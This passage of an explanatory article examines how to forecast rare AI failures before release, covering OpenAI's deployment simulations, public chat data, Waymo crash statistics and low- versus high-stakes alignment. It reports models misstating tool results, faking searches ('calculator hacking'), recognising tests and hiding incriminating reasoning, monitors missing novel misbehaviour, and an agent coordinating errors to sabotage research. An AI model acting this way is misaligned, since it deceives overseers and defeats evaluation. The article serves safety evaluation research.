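Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not show a change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts was right in seven. On the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts did slightly better, with nine correct predictions to the simulation's eight.

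The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others and any sensible forecast would get that roughly right. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation for GPT-5.4 is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change since GPT-5.2. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, as flags per 100,000 replies.

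| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It incorrectly predicted that GPT-5.4 would invent facts half as often as GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 did so slightly more often.

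Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming no change. It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that it did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which matter most for a release decision. However, nobody knows in advance which behaviours those will be, and a forecast of no change will always be wrong about them by at least that factor.

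The comparison with Challenging Prompts is fairer. The researchers converted the prompt scores into rates using the relationship between scores and real rates for earlier models. The simulation was closer to the real rate for six of nine behaviours, and its average advantage was barely statistically significant. The researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The advantage was not significant when they used the forecasts registered before the release.

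The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. If the simulation used all of the study's roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast came from about three flagged replies. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for three failures in 200,000 is 3.9 per 100,000, and the real rate was nine times that. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain such a difference, so one of the assumptions behind the bound must have failed.

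### Changed conversations and an imperfect test environment

Forecasts from old conversations can be wrong because users may bring different conversations to the new model, which changes P in the sum for p, or because the model may behave differently in the test system than in ChatGPT, which changes F. To separate these errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. Any difference between those results and the real rates came from the test system, and any difference from the forecasts came from the change in conversations.

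The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was generating the test replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected. The two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled each other out, so correcting only one could make some forecasts worse.

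This is encouraging for companies that test on logged conversations, at least when a model replaces a similar one within a few months. It also means the billing company has to run its 3,000 conversations through the same documents, filters and account tools that customers will use. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would raise its limit of 500 serious failures a month to more than 10,000.

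Failure rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the variation between one model and the next, but for the behaviours whose rates varied most, the change of model made the larger difference. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users were not the only cause of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

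### Models that recognise tests

A test that covers the right topics in the right proportions can still be unrepresentative if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose the billing assistant is more careful when it classifies a conversation as a test, and fails in 0.01 per cent of those conversations but in 0.1 per cent of others. If it correctly classifies 99 per cent of test conversations and mistakes 5 per cent of real ones for tests, the company will measure a failure rate of 0.011 per cent, while the rate in use is 0.096 per cent. The company would expect about 55 serious failures a month and get about 480.

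To find out how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

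A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the researchers also looked in the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs on two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. The rate in the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. OpenAI notes elsewhere that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

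### Simulated tools for agents

Agents are harder to test on old tasks because a single task can involve hundreds of actions on files and online services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They used only tasks for which they could restore the code to its state at the time. To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated run of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original run, the restored code, a database of past tool responses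 and read-only access to online services. With all of these, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

When they ran GPT-5.4 again on tasks from its own period of use, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use. This is better evidence than the judge's guesses, because a simulation can look realistic and still leave out what causes rare failures. If most serious failures follow an unusual error message that appears in one task in 10,000, leaving that message out would hardly help the judge recognise the simulation, but it would make the agent look much safer.

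### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private logs. The closest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

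Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well WildChat predicts the rates of 19 kinds of behaviour in five OpenAI models. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours involving agents and tools, such as false claims about tool results, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little agent or tool use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consist only of a greeting.

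Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. When the grader could not see it, the average error for the dishonest behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but predictions of how often models hide their uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For 11 of them, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether both methods detect serious misbehaviour or mostly measure general quality. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies. Nobody could compare the results with real failure rates without the other companies' private data.

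### Rare failures and new abilities

A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. OpenAI says the simulation, as tested, cannot measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A service that handles a billion messages a day would have 5,000 failures a day at that rate. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations and correcting for the choice, as in importance sampling, but they have not yet tested this.

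The simulation might also miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track, so another automated check searches the simulated replies for anything new. This check would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, but that is only one case, and the behaviour is fairly common.

The researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They conclude that none occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations, assuming that there were at most ten new kinds and that the check finds any kind with ten or more examples. A kind that occurred at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing any of ten such kinds is therefore at most 5 per cent. The conclusion does not hold if the check overlooks some kinds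 of misbehaviour however often they occur.

Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. If a new version of the billing assistant can issue refunds, the logs will contain no conversations in which a customer tries to get a refund from it. The simulation covers only the next reply, so it leaves out how users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the four models in the study had similar abilities.

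### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in some of its system cards, the reports on safety testing that it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 0.056 per cent of the model's replies might break OpenAI's harassment policy. OpenAI expected a lower rate in practice because the estimate did not account for the filters and other safeguards around the model. It called the method experimental and warned that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

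The same card reports that OpenAI's monitor for coding agents caught 97.6 per cent of serious misbehaviour in repeated checks of 21 known cases. But when the researchers removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, it rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious. A grader like this one may therefore work well on known failures but underrate new ones.

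OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 runs by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53 per cent. With counts this small, chance alone means the true fall could be roughly 30 to 70 per cent. No run received the highest severity rating, which gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the rate of such misbehaviour if the monitor misses nothing.

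These simulations were easier to recognise as tests than the earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, which used a mixture of models. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra had 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring only if the models' written reasoning shows when they suspect a test, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Transformer, a news site, reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought its tests of the model were of limited use because the model recognised them so often.

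These figures do not yet add to the evidence that the method works, because a system card published on the day of release can contain a forecast but not its outcome. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have repeated the full comparison. The closest outside work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before releasing changes. It reports that the simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. But Nubank replaces any tool that changes a record with artificial responses, so the simulations do not test delays, stored data or side effects. Nubank uses them to screen out bad versions and relies on results from real customers to decide what to release.

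## Crash statistics for driverless cars

OpenAI keeps its counts for ChatGPT private, but there is a large public record of driverless car failures. Companies that run these cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, which publishes the reports. Failure rates are usually given per mile and can be compared with the rate for human drivers, whereas the billing company has no human rate to compare with.

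### How many miles a safety claim needs

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. The benchmark was the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

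Showing an improvement takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the cars' true rate, the number of miles is

n = λ₁ · [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]²,

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80 per cent chance that the test succeeds. The table gives the distances for three kinds of event.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
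| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the last row depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If the death rate is only 5 per cent lower than that of human drivers, the required distance is 215 billion miles. For much safer cars, it is far shorter. The formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths, but an exact calculation shows that cars with a fifth of the human death rate would have an 87 per cent chance of passing a 580-million-mile test that allows at most two deaths.

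Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish that driverless cars were safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that it now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but it drives them on public roads as a commercial service, so most of the evidence comes after release.

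### What prior evidence saves

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to the RAND figures. Their assessor starts with confidence c that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. The worst prior puts the remaining probability on a car very slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the unsafe car most likely to complete a long test without a death. Confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver then reaches 95 per cent after

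n = ln[19(1 − c)/c]/(p − ε)

miles without a death, where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it.

| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times as safe | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

An assessor who starts with 50 per cent confidence needs almost exactly the RAND distance. One who starts with 90 per cent needs a much shorter distance, because the test only has to raise confidence to 95 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this initial confidence could come from simulations and from a simple safety system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would also want to know how often similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be safe.

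A single death removes the saving. The same method then requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, while the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to about 435 million. The assessor's 90 per cent confidence that the car meets the target allows any death rate from the target down to one in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues consider possible. After a death, the worst prior consistent with that belief puts the whole 90 per cent at this lowest rate. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so under this prior it is very strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

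### Waymo's record and its human benchmark

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. These figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate. There were about 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82 per cent fewer than the 1,024 expected at the human rate. All the counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

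The comparison depends on how well the human benchmark matches Waymo's driving. The human rate of serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix, so Waymo uses police crash records and traffic data from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison.

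Waymo also raises the human injury rate to correct for unreported crashes. Waymo must report any contact that results in damage or injury, whereas NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Without the correction, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct the human rate for serious crashes, so that comparison may slightly favour human drivers.

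A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or vehicles in crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one vehicle in a crash for every 100 miles driven. Waymo counts only its own cars' miles, so it compares vehicles in crashes per mile for its cars and for human drivers. Comparing its cars with the number of human crashes per mile would make them look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

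The benchmark still doesn't adjust for time of day, which affects crash rates, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent below those for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent below those for recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The crash data also leave out crashes that a Waymo car may have helped cause without touching anyone, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either.

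The methods appeared in peer-reviewed papers, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan thinks Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare crash rates directly, and that the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. Waymo itself published her comments, so they carry less weight than an independent reanalysis would. US safety agencies have challenged Waymo over particular kinds of behaviour, which the average crash rate does not measure.

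The average also combines very different kinds of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. On roads where most of human drivers' injury crashes are rear-end crashes, we would expect an overall reduction closer to 48 per cent than to 82.

### What the record shows about deaths

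At the RAND rate, human driving would lead to about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. The rate is only a rough benchmark for Waymo because it is a 2013 national rate that includes freeways and motorcycles.

Waymo does not publish deaths separately, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so if its data are complete, at most three of its crashes were fatal. With no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate at 95% confidence would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. With one death it would be 1.75, and with three it would be 2.86. Even a count of zero deaths therefore could not show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

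Less severe crashes provide indirect evidence. Bishop (2016) argued in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the number of crashes might be the more important measure, because seat belts and airbags will still prevent many deaths in driverless cars. By the figures above, human driving causes about one death for every 20 serious crashes. If the same ratio applied to Waymo, its three serious crashes would imply about 0.15 deaths, a reduction of 95 per cent.

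A large reduction in deaths therefore seems likely, but three crashes are far too few to check the ratio. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. However, human drivers had caused all these crashes, so the simulation could not reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

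### New cities and new software

Data from five cities combined provide strong evidence about serious crashes, but data from some of the individual cities provide little. The table gives Waymo's serious crashes, the number expected at the human rate, and the 95% upper confidence bound on Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate. The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

| City | Million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Upper bound, as a share of the human rate |
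|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92 | 9.5 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82 | 33 | 2 | 19 per cent |
| Los Angeles | 67 | 10 | 0 | 30 per cent |
| Austin | 21 | 3.6 | 0 | 84 per cent |
| Atlanta | 9 | 1.9 | 0 | 158 per cent |
| All five | 271 | 58 | 3 | 13 per cent |

Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but the data do not rule out a rate higher than that of human drivers. Atlanta's less severe crashes are more informative, with about seven injury crashes instead of the 56 expected at the human rate. The results in cities where Waymo has operated longer are also a good reason to expect a low rate of serious crashes in Atlanta.

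Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a car must drive in a second city to support a claim about deaths there. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city, which is enough for an assessor who began with 90 per cent confidence in its safety. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further miles there. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident of this, the car needs 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong belief about the car's safety applies only to the first city. The same figures apply to a new software version in the same city.

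Waymo also pools the miles from all versions of its driverless software, since dividing them would leave too few for each version. A bad version could therefore go unnoticed in the total. The software in its school-bus recall was in wide use for about nine weeks in autumn 2025, when Waymo was driving about two million miles a week according to NHTSA, which gives about 18 million miles. If that software had caused serious crashes at ten times Waymo's average rate, it would have added about two serious crashes, and the overall reduction would have been 91 per cent instead of 95.

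About 14 million miles without a serious crash are enough to show that a version of the driving software has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. Showing the same for deaths takes 275 million miles without a death. At its current rate of driving, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for 16 months to cover that distance.

### Cars that passed stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a Waymo software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behavior. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the lights were still flashing. All 3,067 cars had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 resulting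 traffic citations and no collisions, and it updated the whole fleet by 17 November.

These violations did not appear in the crash statistics because nobody was hit. Even a count of violations per mile would have looked reassuring, since 12 in about 18 million miles is one every 1.5 million miles. The relevant rate is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. If a car has one such encounter every 10,000 miles, the cars had 1,800 encounters and failed in at least one of every 150. The true rate could be much higher, because police can issue citations only for violations that someone records. A road test during the summer holidays would have included almost no school buses.

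NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 after a single reported incident, reasoning that Waymo drove so many miles that there had probably been others. In a later email to Waymo, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. The district had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. This would remove most of the dangerous demands from the operational profile even if the software did not improve.

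One violation after the update had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Changing the software's priorities could not have prevented this mistake. The failure rate of such a car depends partly on the people who assist it.

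Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's cars might break this rule less often than people do. Waymo looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but NHTSA treats the behaviour as a safety defect whether or not the cars are safer than human drivers on average.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations happened after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is some evidence of improvement, though the period includes the summer holidays.

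### Failures across the whole fleet

All the cars in a driverless fleet can acquire the same fault on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The error bars on Waymo's crash rates are calculated as if crashes were independent, and three serious crashes are too few to test whether they are. A faulty update that caused 55 serious crashes before Waymo withdrew it would cancel the entire reduction in serious crashes since the service began.

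An outside event can also affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo's data include a stopped car only if a collision follows, so blocked streets do not affect its crash rate, even if an ambulance cannot get through. Remote assistance can make such an event worse, because a staff large enough for an ordinary day may be too small when hundreds of cars need help at the same time.

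An average of how often cars stop would hide simultaneous stops, just as an average would hide the billing assistant's bursts of failures. If 500 cars all stop for the same two hours once a year, they lose the same amount of working time as if each broke down for two hours at a different time, but they could block a city's main roads. To describe this risk, a company would have to report the largest number of cars that stopped at the same time.

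## When an average over ordinary inputs is enough

Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is an average over ordinary driving. Neither that figure nor the billing assistant's bounds limit the worst thing these systems could do. Someone who worries only about accidents can still have good reasons to accept an average. If a system handles N demands, fails on a share p of them, and each failure causes harm h on average, the expected harm is N · p · h. For the billing assistant at the bound of 0.1 per cent, with $50 of harm per serious failure, the expected harm is $25,000 a month. The company can budget for this sum and work on the failures that add most to it.

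This reasoning depends on four premises:

- Inputs arrive without regard to whether they cause failures.
- Harm adds up, so that 100 failures do 100 times as much harm as one.
- No single failure is beyond recovery.
- The company knows how much people will use the system.

### Inputs that somebody selects

Suppose that one ordinary conversation in a million contains a wording that makes the assistant reveal another customer's address. At 500,000 conversations a month, this happens by accident about once every two months. A script that sends ten ordinary messages a second would find such a wording by chance in about 28 hours on average, and a person who learns from the replies could be much quicker. If the wording then spreads to one conversation in 1,000, the assistant reveals an address 500 times a month. For a user who sends only that wording, the failure rate is a million times the ordinary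 one. The density ratio between use and test limits how far the failure rate can rise, but that limit is too high here to give any protection.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes two ways users can find failures that testers missed. They may explore kinds of input the testers never considered, or search deliberately with more resources than the testers had.

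Users can select for failures without malice. Suppose some customers wrongly believe that the company owes them a refund, and they reword the question until the assistant agrees. If it mistakenly agrees 2 per cent of the time, a customer is more likely than not to have received a yes after 35 attempts, and anyone who persists long enough will get one. The failure rate per conversation is still 2 per cent, but customers ignore the correct answers and act on the false promise.

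A company can also select hard inputs through the way it organises work. Suppose that 1 per cent of billing questions are hard, and that the assistant fails on 4 per cent of those and 0.02 per cent of the rest. A test on ordinary logs gives an average failure rate of 0.06 per cent. The company then has its staff answer the questions first and send the assistant only the 5,000 hard ones a month that they cannot solve. A manager who applied the measured rate would expect three failures a month, but the assistant would have 200.

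The company can correct for this kind of selection by testing on a sample of the cases its staff pass on, because these cases follow a stable pattern. But someone searching for failures switches to new inputs whenever the company fixes a weakness, so no earlier sample represents what that person will try next.

The amount of use is easier to deal with. A company can count the conversations on its own service and cap them if necessary. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can do neither, so it cannot say how many failures to expect, even though it may be able to state a failure rate for a given kind of use.

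### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what their developers intend (AI alignment), draws a distinction based on whether harm adds up and whether people can recover from it. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Developers then need to care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers can retrain it before the damage becomes serious.

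In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most harm that any single decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can correct it. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρ · k · √T.

Because of the square root, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. The limit is useful only if ρk, the damage that the system could do before a correction, is small compared with everything at stake. If a wrong answer about a bill costs at most $200 and a correction takes a month, ρk is $100 million, because it allows for all 500,000 of that month's conversations going wrong. If the company can correct the assistant within an hour, ρk is about $137,000. Halving the correction time therefore reduces ρk as much as halving the maximum damage per decision.

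Christiano's argument depends on an accurate measure of how good each decision was. Mathematicians have proved the square-root limit for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, where Christiano expects something similar to hold. The argument also depends on developers continuing to measure and retrain, so a single test of 3,000 conversations provides much less protection.

A system can cause harm even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. If people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". The average failure rate cannot show this decline if the judge does not recognise the pieces as failures.

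*Low vs high stakes alignment*, a researcher's notes on the distinction, describes a case that fits neither side well, in which a catastrophe has 100 preconditions, each harmless in itself. The decisions that bring about the first 99 add up to zero harm, and only the last one does much damage. The notes also point out that the high-stakes problem is not simply a harder version of the low-stakes one, because it concerns single disastrous actions and leaves out harm that builds up through many small steps.

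In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to use the low-stakes idea in a safety argument for an AI agent that does research in a datacentre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the agent delivers a paper and the developers reset the datacentre. The researchers would use training to limit the share of the agent's actions that are bad, then argue that sabotaging the research requires more bad actions than the agent can take before the reset. They cannot tell which errors the training would leave, so they assume every remaining error is the most harmful one available.

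In an invented example, the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that makes ten errors in one run out of ten, and none in the others, has the same error rate and a 10 per cent chance of sabotage. An agent that coordinated its errors would show this pattern, so the developers need to limit the number of errors in each run as well as the average error rate. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably will not be low-stakes.

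Good performance later cannot make up for an irrecoverable failure, just as a driverless car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes that later performance can make up for any failure. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. A learner with no other information cannot find out which is which without risking low rewards forever.

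Their solution is to let the learner ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that the learner's average performance can approach the mentor's, even as it asks less and less often, if what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The billing assistant can do something similar by handing unusual cases to a human, but only if it recognises them as unusual.

### One failure in ten million conversations

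Even when harm adds up, a very rare failure can account for most of it. Suppose a later version of the assistant can search the whole customer database, and in one conversation in ten million it sends the database to a stranger, costing the company $50 million. The table compares this failure with the ordinary ones.

| Failure | Share of conversations | Cost of each | Expected cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
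| Wrong answer about a bill | 0.1 per cent | $50 | $25,000 |
| Database sent to a stranger | 0.00001 per cent | $50 million | $2.5 million |

Leaks raise the overall failure rate from 0.1 to 0.10001 per cent and the expected cost by a factor of about 100. A test of 3,000 conversations has a 0.03 per cent chance of including a leak. The company has a 55 per cent chance of having no leak in its first year, in which case it could easily conclude that the assistant costs it $25,000 a month. To show with 95 per cent confidence that leaks add no more than $25,000 a month to the expected cost, it would need three billion conversations without a leak, or 500 years of traffic.

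Expected cost may also be the wrong measure. If the assistant saves $3 million a month in wages, it is worth having on average, since its failures cost about $2.5 million a month. But if the company passes the savings on to its customers and cannot survive a $50 million loss, it has a 95 per cent chance of going out of business within five years.

Whether common or rare failures do more total harm depends on how quickly the harm per failure rises as failures become rarer. If failures that are ten times as rare are only five times as harmful, the common ones do most of the harm, and an ordinary test measures most of it. If they are 20 times as harmful, each tenfold drop in frequency doubles the expected harm, so failures 100,000 times as rare as the common ones do 32 times as much harm in total.

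The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of such failures from a network's internal workings, without first finding one. In its example, an action is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and the internal features that make it extreme in each respect are active one time in 100. Multiplying these 20 probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, assuming the features are independent. If a single cause activated all of them, the probability could be as high as one in 100. In the Center's experiments, its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling.

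### What a worst-case guarantee costs

A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set, however rare. It needs no operational profile and holds even if people search for failures, so it would solve both the selection problem and the problem of unknown use.

In principle, developers could rule out catastrophic failures by running the system in every possible situation and training it until none remained. *Low vs high stakes alignment* notes that the number of situations makes this impossible even for a chess program. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word messages. In adversarial training, people or programs search for failures instead, and developers train the system to avoid the ones they find. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried this on a language-generation task and built a tool to help people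 find failures. The method improves performance on difficult inputs, but a search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none.

A company can also get a guarantee by restricting the system. Suppose it could rule out serious wrong answers by sending its staff every conversation it cannot prove safe, and these were 30 per cent of the total. At $6 of staff time each, this would cost $900,000 a month and prevent $25,000 of harm. An engineer who faces only accidents, and whose customers can get a wrong bill corrected, would reasonably decline the guarantee. Removing a one-in-a-million failure that costs $50 would save only $25 a month.

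Programmers make the same choice when they use Quicksort, a method for sorting lists. Sorting a million items typically takes tens of millions of comparisons, but an unlucky order can require hundreds of billions. Such orders rarely arise by chance, so programmers accept the risk unless an attacker can choose the list.

The decision is different for the database leak. Conventional code that prevents the assistant from reading more than one customer's records would be worth up to $2.5 million a month, so the company can accept an average for wrong answers but require a guarantee against leaks. Williams and colleagues also consider stress tests crucial for rare, severe risks.

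### When nobody knows what kind of failure to expect

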